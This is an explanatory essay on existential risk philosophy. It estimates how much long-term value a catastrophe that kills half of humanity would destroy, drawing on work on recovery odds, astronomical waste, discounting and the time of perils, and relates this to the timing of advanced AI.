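# How much long-term value a recoverable global catastrophe destroys, and what follows for delaying AI

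## What a recoverable catastrophe is and what it could cost

A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. To compare such a catastrophe with one that kills everyone, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considered three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. He thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he believed most people would say the opposite.

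Parfit's reason was that most of history may still be to come. Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, everything so far would fill a fraction of a second. Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would point to the happiness that extinction would prevent. People who care far more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world than about the sum of happiness would say that the highest achievements of these kinds still lie ahead.

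Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild and regain humanity's long-term future, but he did not argue for this in that passage. With today's population, there would be about 80 million survivors. If they rebuild, his ranking looks secure for anyone who gives future people full weight. If they never do, most of what extinction would have destroyed is lost anyway, and the second outcome is much closer in value to the third.

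### Survivable, recoverable and existential catastrophes

A survivable catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but not everyone, and when it strikes, no one knows whether civilization will recover. The catastrophe is recoverable if civilization eventually regains its former technology and institutions. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

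The second half of that last definition matters because humanity can survive an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that humanity survives in much smaller numbers and at subsistence level, with advanced technological civilization never re-emerging. At first, such an event may look exactly like a recoverable one, because the difference depends on what the survivors and their descendants manage to do afterwards.

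We can therefore call a catastrophe recoverable only after humanity has recovered from it. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom described the world wars, the Black Death and similar disasters as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. He could say so because humanity had already recovered, and none of those disasters came close to killing half of all people.

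Greaves illustrates the general point with a dictatorship that takes over the whole world and looks permanent. People living just after the takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, but they could not be certain, because the regime might still fall. One remedy is to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An event then qualifies if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future, perhaps 50% or 90%. Under that definition, however, an event could be an existential catastrophe when it strikes and still turn out to be recoverable. It is less confusing to use "existential" and "recoverable" to describe how things actually turn out, although nobody can then apply either word with certainty in advance.

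Beforehand, then, a decision-maker faces a survivable catastrophe with some chance of recovery, and recovery can fail in more than one way. In Wiblin and Harris (2021), *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, Rodriguez considered two routes from collapse to extinction. In direct extinction, nearly everyone dies in the catastrophe and the rest die fairly soon after, for instance from hunger or cold. In indirect extinction, the survivors live on for hundreds or thousands of years without regaining present technology, and then an asteroid or a supervolcano kills them. Recovery also fails in Greaves's subsistence world, where people survive but never rebuild.

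### Whose losses count

On the impersonal view, future lives count in full, including those of people whose existence depends on what is done today. Parfit considers a couple deciding whether to have another child, whose life would be well worth living and whose birth would leave everyone else, on balance, neither better nor worse off. Some people think the couple still have a moral reason to have the child, because an extra good life makes the world better. Applied to a billion years of possible lives, the same reasoning implies that extinction would be an immense loss. The best-known version of the view, Parfit's Impersonal Total Principle, ranks outcomes by the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living. It implies that some enormous population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion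 and found it very hard to accept, so the impersonal view has unsolved problems too.

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. On these views, failing to create a happy person is no loss, because that person never exists to miss out. Parfit rejected this idea as a full account of why people should benefit one another, and one of his cases against it involves a catastrophe. A community adopts an energy policy that raises its standard of living but leaves nuclear waste in the ground. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation, which gives thousands of people a disease that kills them at about the age of 40. A safer policy would have changed the details of everyone's lives, so different children would have been born over the generations and none of the victims would have existed. Their lives were worth living, so the choice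 was not worse for any of them. Parfit still thought the choice clearly had a bad effect. A defender of the person-affecting view has to deny this or object to the policy on other grounds, such as that it violated the victims' rights.

The present-generation account, the simplest in the family, counts only the life-years and welfare of people now alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gives a reason why person-affecting views tend to come close to it in practice. Any action with a significant effect on the future very probably changes which sperm fertilize which eggs, so competing actions lead to different sets of future people. Hardly any future person is then better or worse off because of the choice, and what remains is its effect on people who already exist. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, adopts this accounting and rounds the average remaining lifetime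 of people alive today to 40 years. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the paper, he wrote that he would not argue for the stance as the correct one, only that it may be a component of a more plausible view.

### The example catastrophe

The example catastrophe is a hypothetical event that kills half of the roughly eight billion people now alive and sets technology back 200 years. These numbers are assumptions, not forecasts, and they let us compare how much value the same event destroys under different accounts.

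A setback of 200 years means that a civilization which recovers will reach each later milestone about two centuries late. It need not mean a return to the life of the 1820s. Rodriguez finds it hard to imagine survivors losing the germ theory of disease, for instance, and they would have manuals and old machines to learn from. A shortage of people would probably not hold up recovery. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that world population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2.2% a year. At that rate, a halved population would return to its old size in about 32 years. In her slower case, a farming society recovers from a 90% loss in about 240 years. At the same rate, it would recover from a 50% loss in about 72 years.

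The cost of the example catastrophe has four parts:

- The delay: whatever good lay ahead comes about 200 years later. Bostrom's term for the good lives that go unlived while space settlement waits is "astronomical waste".
- The chance of no recovery, in which case the future that Parfit had in mind never comes.
- The changed prospects of a rebuilt civilization, which might have less accessible fuel and ore, or different values, and might for such reasons be more or less likely than the present one to reach a good future.
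- The harm to people now alive, meaning four billion deaths and the hunger, grief and lost years of the other four billion.

On the present-generation account, the fourth part is the whole loss, and the other three matter only so far as people now alive feel their effects. On the impersonal view, all four count, but the fourth is small compared with the rest of the future. If eight billion people lived in each century of Parfit's billion years, there would be 80 million billion people in total, and the four billion who die would be one in twenty million of them. The formula below therefore leaves out the deaths, although they dominate any ordinary description of the event.

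### The unit of extinction

We can measure the three parts that concern the future on a common scale, in units of extinction. One unit is the expected future value that extinction today would destroy, so a catastrophe that destroys half as much causes a loss of 0.5 units. We use expected value because the future might go badly even without a catastrophe. If humanity now had even odds of a great future and would otherwise achieve nothing, one unit would be half the value of that great future.

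Greaves uses the same measure when she compares the expected value lost in an event with the loss from immediate but painless extinction. Both quantities are differences between one future and another, so the comparison doesn't require deciding where zero lies on the scale of value. It does assume that extinction would be an enormous loss, and Greaves notes that it is less clear what person-affecting views imply about that. Life-years are the more natural measure for the present-generation account.

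In words, the impersonal cost is the share of value lost to delay, plus the chance that civilization never recovers, plus the chance that it does recover multiplied by the fall in its prospects. As a formula:

c = d + (1 − R) + R × s

Here c is the cost in units of extinction, d is the share lost to delay, R is the chance of recovery, and s is the proportional fall in prospects after recovery. For example, s would be 0.1 if a rebuilt civilization's prospects were nine tenths as good as today's, and negative if they were better than today's.

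The formula comes from considering two possible outcomes. With probability 1 − R, civilization never recovers and the whole unit is lost. With probability R, it recovers and keeps a fraction 1 − s of its former prospects, and the delay then removes a share d of what remains. The expected remainder is R × (1 − s) × (1 − d), and the exact loss is one minus that product. Multiplied out, this differs from the formula only in the delay term, which applies just to the outcome where civilization recovers. Because d compares a couple of centuries with a future that could last a billion years or far longer, it is small enough to simply add.

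If R is 0.9 and s is 0.1, to use made-up figures, the chance of no recovery contributes 0.1 and the worse prospects after recovery contribute 0.09, so the catastrophe destroys about a fifth as much value as extinction would. Parfit's claim holds most strongly when recovery is certain and prospects are unchanged, because R is then 1, s is 0, and only d remains. But c can rise above 1 if the rebuilt world is likely to be so bad that extinction would have been better.

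The term 1 − R probably makes the cost look slightly too high, because it treats a world that never recovers as worth no more than an empty one, although its people might have lives well worth living. The size of this error depends on the future used for comparison. A permanent farming society on one planet would have almost none of the value of a civilization spread over many stars, but it could have a much larger share of the value of a billion years of life on Earth at present numbers.

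### State risk, transition risk and the timing of AI

A catastrophe of this kind also becomes more likely the longer the world stays in its present condition. A danger that accumulates for as long as a vulnerable condition lasts is called a state risk. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which, without efforts to deflect the asteroid, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to about 10% over a decade and 63% over a century.

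A transition risk is a one-off danger that comes from leaving the vulnerable condition. The standard example is building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. The danger arises when the step begins, and delaying the step does not by itself increase the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) credits the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "step risk" for transition risk, and credits the term "transition risk" to the philosopher Toby Ord.

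Delaying advanced AI gives safety researchers more time to make the transition less dangerous, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer to wars and pandemics that a well-behaved superintelligence might help prevent. Some of those disasters would leave survivors, so on the impersonal view the harm from waiting depends partly on c. Someone who counts only people now alive has to measure that harm in life-years, including those lost by people who would die before any medical benefits of AI reached them.

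## What a pure delay costs

If recovery is certain and prospects are unchanged, the only impersonal loss from the example catastrophe is d, the value lost to a 200-year delay. By the calculation in *Astronomical Waste*, this loss is vastly larger than the death toll when counted in lives, but close to nothing as a share of the future's value.

### Counting the unlived lives

Bostrom starts from the energy of the stars, which now goes to waste but could be used by an advanced civilization. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10^13 stars. A planet-sized computer built with advanced nanotechnology and powered by one star might perform 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10^17, and simulating an environment detailed enough for ordinary human experiences would add little to that.

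Dividing 10^42 by 10^17 gives 10^25 simulated minds per star, so 10^13 stars could support 10^38 minds at once. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10^28 lives per second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10^29.

Because some readers will doubt that a simulated mind is a person, Bostrom adds a lower bound that counts only biological humans. If an average star could sustain 10^10 of them, the supercluster could hold 10^23, and the loss is still more than 10^13 lives per second. He leaves out a published estimate of 10^46 lives per century because it assumes that a civilization could put all the wasted energy to good use, which no known technology comes close to doing.

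At these rates, a 200-year delay prevents 2 × 10^38 simulated lives or 2 × 10^23 biological ones. Even the smaller number is 50 trillion lives for each of the four billion people who die in the example catastrophe.

### Why safety still comes before speed

Bostrom concluded from these numbers that preventing existential catastrophe matters more than developing technology as fast as possible, because such a catastrophe would forfeit the same resources. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas human choices might realistically hasten or delay space settlement by years or decades, so a delay would lose only a small share of those resources.

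If a future produces value at a steady rate for T years and ends on a fixed date, starting it D years late destroys D/T of its value. Raising the probability of existential catastrophe by p destroys p of its expected value. The two losses are equal when D = p × T, so if T is a billion years, a delay of 10 million years loses as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the probability of catastrophe. Bostrom therefore concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk first, and that even a slight effect on whether we settle space outweighs any effect on when we do.

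For the example catastrophe, the same fraction is 200 years out of a billion, or 2 × 10^-7, so the delay destroys one five-millionth as much value as extinction would. Raising extinction risk by 0.00002 percentage points would do equal damage.

A delay can lose an enormous number of lives and still only a tiny share of the future, because a billion years contains ten million centuries. At 10^38 lives per century, the whole future holds 10^45 lives, so a loss of 2 × 10^38 is one in five million. The proportion is the same with biological humans only, where the loss is 2 × 10^23 out of 10^30. It also stays the same if space settlement is unlikely. If humanity had only a 1% chance of ever settling the supercluster, the expected losses from delay and from extinction would both be a hundredth as large.

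Someone who simply adds up lives must accept the odd conclusion that the delay is a far worse part of the catastrophe than the four billion deaths, and that both are trivial beside extinction. The EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction, which he was weighing against the waste from delay. This loose usage makes the comparison harder to follow.

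### Galaxies moving out of reach

Astronomy offers a check on the billion-year horizon, which is a round number. The expansion of space is carrying distant galaxies away, so a civilization that sets out later can reach fewer of them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) calculates how quickly this happens for the "affectable universe", the region that a signal leaving Earth today could ever reach. This region has a radius of about 16.5 billion light years and contains some 20 billion galaxies. Its radius shrinks by about one light year per year, so each year it loses one part in five billion of its volume and around three galaxies.

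A delay of 200 years therefore puts about 600 galaxies permanently out of reach. That is 4 × 10^-8 of the total, a fifth of the share that the billion-year horizon gave. Losing 1% of the volume takes about 50 million years, so by this measure one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of 50 million years rather than 10 million. Much longer delays do become expensive:

| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost |
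| --- | --- |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |

These proportions hardly change with spacecraft speed, as long as it is at least 2% of the speed of light. They depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating. Ord warns that this is not settled science, and that the limits might not hold under a different model.

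A cruder estimate, cited in the EA Forum entry and due to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, uses only the age of the universe. Since the universe is very roughly 10 billion years old, we shouldn't expect cosmic processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. At that rate, a 200-year delay would lose 2 × 10^-8 of the potential. The three estimates differ by a factor of ten, but on all of them the loss from delay is negligible compared with the loss from extinction.

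### Resources, value and the date of the end

More stars might not mean proportionally more value. To show how this affects the loss from delay, we can use the approach in Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, which plots the value humanity produces each year as a curve over time. A delay slides the curve to the right. If humanity's end date is fixed, the delay adds some years at roughly the present level and cuts off the same number at the final level. The value lost is the difference between final and present value per year, multiplied by the length of the delay. It does not depend directly on the total length of the future.

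If extra resources eventually stop adding value, the final level of value is lower and the delay loses less. In the extreme case, where the last centuries are no better than this one, an ordinary delay loses nothing, but extinction still destroys the value of every remaining century. After the example catastrophe, some value would still be lost, because the added years would be worse than today's. Bostrom's enormous absolute numbers depend on value growing with resources, but his ranking of safety above speed holds even if it doesn't.

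Growth that never levels off has the opposite effect, because a delay then cuts off the final years, which are the most valuable. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) models settlers spreading outwards at constant speed, so the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. If value followed that pattern for a billion years, the loss from a short delay would be four times the steady-rate figure, or 8 × 10^-7 units in the example, which is still less than a millionth of a unit.

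Some theories of value do not add up lives. If a theory ranks populations by their average welfare, for instance, it is less obvious that a huge future matters hugely. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) concludes that arguments from astronomical scale can still succeed on such theories if the background population, whose lives the choice does not affect, is also astronomically large.

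The assumption of a fixed end date matters more than any of this. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) describes a hypothetical technology so destructive that extinction follows soon after its discovery. A civilization set back 200 years would discover the technology and die out 200 years later than it otherwise would have. Its history would be the same, but with two poorer centuries added. If life in those centuries was worth living, the delay would be a small gain.

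Whether a delay reduces long-term value depends on what finally ends humanity. An asteroid strike or the death of the sun would happen at the same time with or without the delay, but a war fought with future weapons would probably happen later if the weapons were developed later. Bostrom's calculation fits the first kind of ending, and nobody knows which kind to expect.

### What a modest discount rate does

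All the figures so far give a good life the same weight whenever someone lives it, but economists usually give later benefits less weight. If each year counts 1% less than the one before, a future that arrives 200 years late keeps 0.99^200, or about 13%, of its value. The table applies the same formula to several rates and treats the value of the rebuilding years as negligible.

| Discount per year | Share of the future lost to a 200-year delay | Delay as bad as one percentage point of extinction risk |
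| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 87% | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 18% | 10 years |
| 0.01% | 2% | 100 years |
| one part in a billion | 0.00002% | 10 million years |

The last row reproduces Bostrom's result, so his trade-off between delay and risk requires a discount rate of almost exactly zero. At a rate that many economists would consider low, the equivalent delay falls from 10 million years to one year. Bostrom wrote that some discounting would leave his conclusion unchanged. That is not true of this trade-off, but it is plausible for his claim that the waste is enormous, since 10^13 lives per second can shrink a great deal and remain a very large number.

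Ord goes through the usual reasons to discount. A dollar is worth less to richer people, and money received early can earn interest, but both facts concern money rather than welfare. People may also prefer to have good things sooner, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, and most moral philosophers reject this kind of discounting.

Beard and Kaczmarek's *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* argues that moral concern for future wellbeing should decline over time, based on equality and special duties, among other considerations. These could justify caring more about our grandchildren than about people in the year 5000. But the delay in the example would be a large loss only if concern kept declining at a steady rate for as long as the future lasts. If concern faded over a few centuries and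 then levelled off, nearly all the value of a billion-year future would come after that point, and losing 200 years would again remove almost none of it.

The remaining reason to discount future benefits is risk, since humanity may be gone before a benefit 10,000 years away arrives. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) accepts this reason, but suggests that a mature civilization spreading through space would already have minimized its existential risks and so would have little reason to discount. How much value a delay destroys then depends on how dangerous the future will be.

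### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks it may stay very dangerous. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, takes up a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

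v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like the present one, compared with 999 if r is 0.1%. Thorstad chose 20% to represent the views of people who think existential risk is very high, such as Ord, who has put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

Thorstad does not use the model to calculate the loss from a setback, but the calculation is short. If the example catastrophe sets humanity back two centuries and the risk stays at 20% in each, the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. Everything that would have happened is delayed by two centuries, and happens only if humanity survives them. The delay therefore destroys 36% of the future's expected value, which is 1.44 of the four centuries. That is 0.36 units of extinction, nearly two million times the figure under the billion-year horizon.

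The calculation treats the two centuries of rebuilding as worthless. If life during them were half as good as it is now, the loss would be 18%. The share of value lost stays the same if value grows over time. In Thorstad's variants, where each century is better than the last, the future is worth 20 or even 180 present centuries at the same level of risk, but a two-century delay still removes 36% of that value.

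The 36% loss rests on the questionable assumption that survivors who have lost two centuries of technology would face a 20% risk in each century of rebuilding. Thorstad points out that those who give high estimates mostly fear engineered pandemics and misaligned AI, and that Ord puts the natural risk for the next century at one in ten thousand. If rebuilding societies faced only that natural risk, the two centuries would destroy about 0.02% of the future, even if the 20% risk returned as soon as they had caught up. The actual loss is probably between these two figures, since societies late in the recovery would have dangerous technologies again. Most of the 36% therefore comes from the risk assumed during rebuilding rather than from the delay itself. In the formula for the total loss, it can be counted in d or in s, the fall in prospects, but not in both.

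Even if 20% is much too high, surviving for a billion years would require a very low extinction risk. Thorstad (2023) shows in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million per century to have a one in 100 million chance of surviving that long. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about one in 14 million per century.

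Even without discounting, a delay takes up a larger share of a shorter future. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) mentions a horizon of 200,000 years, roughly what humanity has left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. A 200-year delay is 0.1% of that future, which is still small but 5,000 times its share of a billion-year future.

### Whether the danger will pass

Longtermists, who hold that effects on the far future should largely decide what we do now, reply to Thorstad that humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself and has not yet learned to control that power. If it survives for a few centuries, they say, the risk will drop and stay low. Thorstad agrees that this would change the result. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, the future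 is worth about 641 centuries instead of four. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. But this depends on the period being short. If it lasts for 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the drop in risk will come. The present seems dangerous because technology has become powerful, and future technology will be more powerful still. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a large enough fall in risk. If all nations acted as one, the largest countries would care about the safety of at most 20 times as many people as they do now, because each already contains more than 5% of the world's population. Thorstad thinks the argument needs a change many times larger.

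Thorstad considers an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner the strongest. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes risk depend on consumption, whereas the dangers people fear most come from technology. Safety research can also create dangers, since a device that deflects asteroids from Earth could be used to steer one towards it. And countries tend to underspend on protection that benefits everybody.

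Settling other planets would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad sees little reason to expect a hostile superintelligence or an engineered plague to stop at Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but they are thousands of years in the future.

These objections show that nobody has established the drop in risk, but they give much less support to the assumption that risk will stay near 20% in every century to come. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* found constant risk a strange assumption, because 10^20 people should be harder to wipe out than 10^10. Tarsney considers the time of perils plausible but speculative. He notes that nobody 200 years ago could have imagined the risks that worry us most today, so our failure to imagine what could destroy an interstellar civilization is only weak evidence that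 it would be safe. Thorstad doesn't address the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage such risks. He sets that question aside in a footnote as too large for the paper.

Uncertainty about the level of risk matters too. Tarsney observes that if the risk is constant but unknown, each century of survival is evidence that it is low. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this constant risk is 20% per century and a 10% chance that it is one in ten million per century. The expected future is then about a million centuries long, nearly all of it from the safe case. Losing two centuries reduces the expected future by about 1.5 centuries, or roughly 1.5 millionths of a unit. Most of that loss falls in the dangerous case, which accounts for almost none of the expected value.

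This averaging does not reduce the share of value lost in the time of perils. If safety arrives only with some later technology, and the risk stays at 20% per century until then, a setback adds two dangerous centuries before the long future. It destroys 36% of the 641 centuries, the same share as it did of the four.

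## The chance that civilization does not recover

With a billion-year future, a 200-year delay destroys one five-millionth as much value as extinction would. A one-in-a-million chance that the survivors never rebuild carries an expected loss five times as large as the delay's. Even Luisa Rodriguez's most optimistic estimate of the chance of recovery, 99.99%, leaves an expected loss from failure 500 times as large as the delay's. On the impersonal view, then, the length of the setback hardly matters, and the loss from the example catastrophe depends on whether civilization recovers and what it is like afterwards.

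### Whether the survivors would die out

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Rodriguez examined whether each of three catastrophes would cause human extinction within about a generation.

Her mildest case is a pandemic that kills half of all people but leaves infrastructure and climate intact. She doubts that food, water and power systems would then fail everywhere, but supposes that they do. The four billion survivors would live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores, which she estimates could support billions of people for several months to a year. This estimate is very rough, since it assumes that no food spoils and excludes farm animals. In a later interview, which Wiblin and Harris published, she gave a figure of only a week or two for grain.

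Rodriguez expects violent competition for these supplies to reduce the four billion to between 10 and 100 million. The remaining supplies might then last from one year to more than ten, long enough for people to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects that at least a tenth of them could keep farming. She considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case.

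Carl Shulman, who researches catastrophic risks, thought even this was too pessimistic and rejected the fall to 100 million or fewer. In a comment on Rodriguez's post, he argued that halving the population doubles the stored food, good farmland and accessible fuel per survivor. Farming is a small part of the world economy and much of it produces luxuries, so he expected plenty of spare workers. He also counted the world's billion cattle as an enormous food reserve. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that workers in critical industries would stay at home during a pandemic that deadly, and that the military could not replace them.

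The example catastrophe kills the same share of people as this pandemic, but it also sets technology back 200 years. Such a setback suggests serious damage to infrastructure or institutions, which puts the catastrophe between Rodriguez's first and second cases.

The second case is a nuclear war that kills 90% of people, wrecks infrastructure and causes a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and cools the Earth. Rodriguez assumes that the war destroys 55% of stored supplies, because about 55% of people live in countries that have nuclear weapons or belong to nuclear alliances. In climate models, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5 to 10°C in the Southern Hemisphere. The cooling would last ten years at most. Farming would probably remain possible in Australia and New Zealand, and perhaps in parts of South America and Central Africa. Rodriguez expects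 famine and fighting to leave between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people alive, and considers extinction very unlikely.

A commenter noted that ALLFED, a group that studies how to feed people after global disasters, has found crops that could probably grow in the tropics during a nuclear winter. But farmers mostly grow these crops far from the tropics, so survivors in the tropics would need help from far away.

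In the third case, a war with both nuclear and biological weapons kills 99.99% of people, leaving 800,000. With so few people to feed, spoilage would limit the stores more than consumption would, and Rodriguez expects them to last well over a decade. A breeding population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people. If the survivors were scattered in bands of ten, each band would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Droughts, storms and disease might reduce the total to tens of thousands, but Rodriguez still thinks extinction is fairly unlikely. (One sentence in the post calls it "fairly likely", which Shulman pointed out contradicts her other conclusions.)

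To test these judgements, Rodriguez calculated how pessimistic someone would have to be to expect extinction. If n groups of survivors each have an independent chance q of dying out, the chance that they all do is q^n. The table applies this to the 800,000 survivors in the third case.

| Groups of survivors | Chance that each dies out | Chance that all die out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | about 1 in 3,000 |
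| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | about 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

Rodriguez thinks 90% is the highest plausible figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for a group of 100,000.

The weak point of Rodriguez's calculation is its assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. A nuclear winter would cool every region to some extent, and a disease might reach many groups. If there were a 5% chance of something no group could survive, the risk of extinction would be at least 5% no matter how many groups there were. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would make her calculation too optimistic, but she expects isolation and regional differences to limit them.

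Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or climate. The example catastrophe leaves 50,000 times the higher number. Unless most of those people died soon afterwards, the chance of extinction within a generation would add very little to the expected loss of long-term value.

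Rodriguez deliberately left a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation and permanent dictatorship out of her analysis. Some of these dangers might grow as the survivors recovered. She doubts, for example, that people without working infrastructure could use weapons of mass destruction effectively. A commenter replied that some groups might regain that ability before anyone had restored law, treaties or a balance of power, and that billions of deaths would give them reasons for revenge.

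### How long rebuilding might take

Rodriguez discussed stagnation in a separate draft, written in 2019 and 2020 and released more than two years later with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong. She started from a pessimistic scenario in which the survivors' descendants have lost industry and farming and live by hunting and gathering. People had invented farming independently in several regions after the last glacial period, so she thought they would very likely do so again if the climate allowed.

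The chance of industrializing again is harder to judge because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians believe that ancient Rome or Song dynasty China came close to one, which would suggest that Britain's was not a great fluke. Others think it needed an unusual combination of coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded experiment. Rodriguez's best guess was that if history were run again, industrialization would come an average of 10,000 years after the start of farming, with a 90% range of 500 to 30,000 years. In a more pessimistic version, the average was 90,000 years.

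Survivors would start with advantages that the first farmers lacked, including books, machines to copy and the knowledge that such things are possible. Rodriguez guessed that these would make recovery 3 to 90 times faster, so that it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 on pessimistic assumptions. She then estimated the risk of a natural disaster wiping out humanity before it recovered at 1 in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. That risk adds up to about 0.01% over 100 years and just under 4% over 33,000 years, so she estimated the chance of recovery at 97% to 99.99%.

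The range is narrower than the evidence justifies. The calculation assumes that people will eventually rebuild unless they first die out from natural causes, so it ignores the chance that they can't rebuild or that society settles permanently into a simpler form. It also counts only natural risks, although a half-recovered society might have dangerous weapons.

When Rodriguez released the draft, she said she had come to see stagnation as somewhat more likely than when she wrote it, mainly because of climate change. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. She did not give a revised probability.

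*How long until recovery after collapse?* (Jehn 2024) estimates recovery time differently, by adding up how long each stage of development has typically taken. The move from hunting and gathering to established farming took about 2,000 years, the growth of complex pre-industrial states about 2,500, and industrialization about 500. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. These figures assume a suitable climate and come from different societies, because no single society went through the whole sequence on its own.

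On the billion-year horizon, even a delay of 5,000 years would destroy only five millionths of a unit. Jehn's review matters more for its assessment of which stages are likely to happen at all. Complex states grew out of farming societies independently in China, Europe and the Americas, so Jehn expects survivors who still had farming to reach that level again. But industry arose once and then spread, and it is still unclear why it began in Britain. Jehn concludes that recovery to a pre-industrial level within a few thousand years is likely if the collapse has not ruined the environment, but that further recovery is quite uncertain.

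In one of the studies in the review, Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to reconstruct populations over the last 30,000 years. They found that most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and that societies recovered faster if they had suffered more frequent declines. This is a further reason for caution, because modern civilization has been through few such declines.

Population might not recover as readily as past growth rates suggest. In the 2025 anthology *Essays on Longtermism*, Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue that rapid population growth is not automatic, and that technological progress depends on how many people there are. If the survivors had small families, as people in most rich countries now do, a halved population could keep shrinking. A return to farming might bring back larger families, but we can't assume it would.

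### Doing it again without easy coal

Britain industrialized with coal that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of the most accessible supply. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill gave a quick estimate of a 95% chance of recovery if accessible coal remains and 90% if it does not. On those figures, using up the coal doubles the chance that civilization does not recover, from 5% to 10%, and so roughly doubles the expected long-term value that a collapse destroys.

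Happier World's video *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?* summarizes MacAskill's chapter on collapse and explains why he is fairly optimistic that civilization would recover from a catastrophe that killed 99% of people. The 80 million survivors would be about as many people as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have libraries, tools and buildings, and probably some engineers and chemists among them. Renewable energy would be hard to recreate at first, so they would probably need coal. The video also cites Hiroshima, which had trains and running water within days of the atomic bomb and regained its population within about a decade. That is weak evidence about a global collapse, because the rest of Japan could help. Rome, whose empire collapsed around it, took 1,400 years to regain its peak population.

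Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a handbook for rebuilding civilization, worries more about energy than about farming. In Rodriguez's summary of the book, survivors could find suitable seeds in vaults, get potassium from wood ash and phosphorus from crushed bones, and rotate crops to restore the soil. With good tools, one farm worker could feed five other people, roughly as in Britain after its agricultural revolution. That would free most people for other work, but it would not give them cheap energy. In an *Aeon* essay, Dartnell wrote that an industrial revolution without coal would be "at a minimum, very difficult".

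Metals may be less of a problem. The richest ores are gone, but Jehn notes that much of the metal remains in refined form, and survivors could melt it down. A reader objected that this overlooks energy, since fossil fuels drove industrialization and a society without them might never industrialize again. Another reader replied that some coal is still easy to reach.

The coal shortage would matter less after the example catastrophe than after one that kills 99% of people. Even with technology from two centuries ago, four billion survivors would still have today's mines and plenty of people to work them. The shortage would be a much bigger obstacle if recovery stalled for thousands of years, because by then the mines would have flooded and most of the machines would have rusted away.

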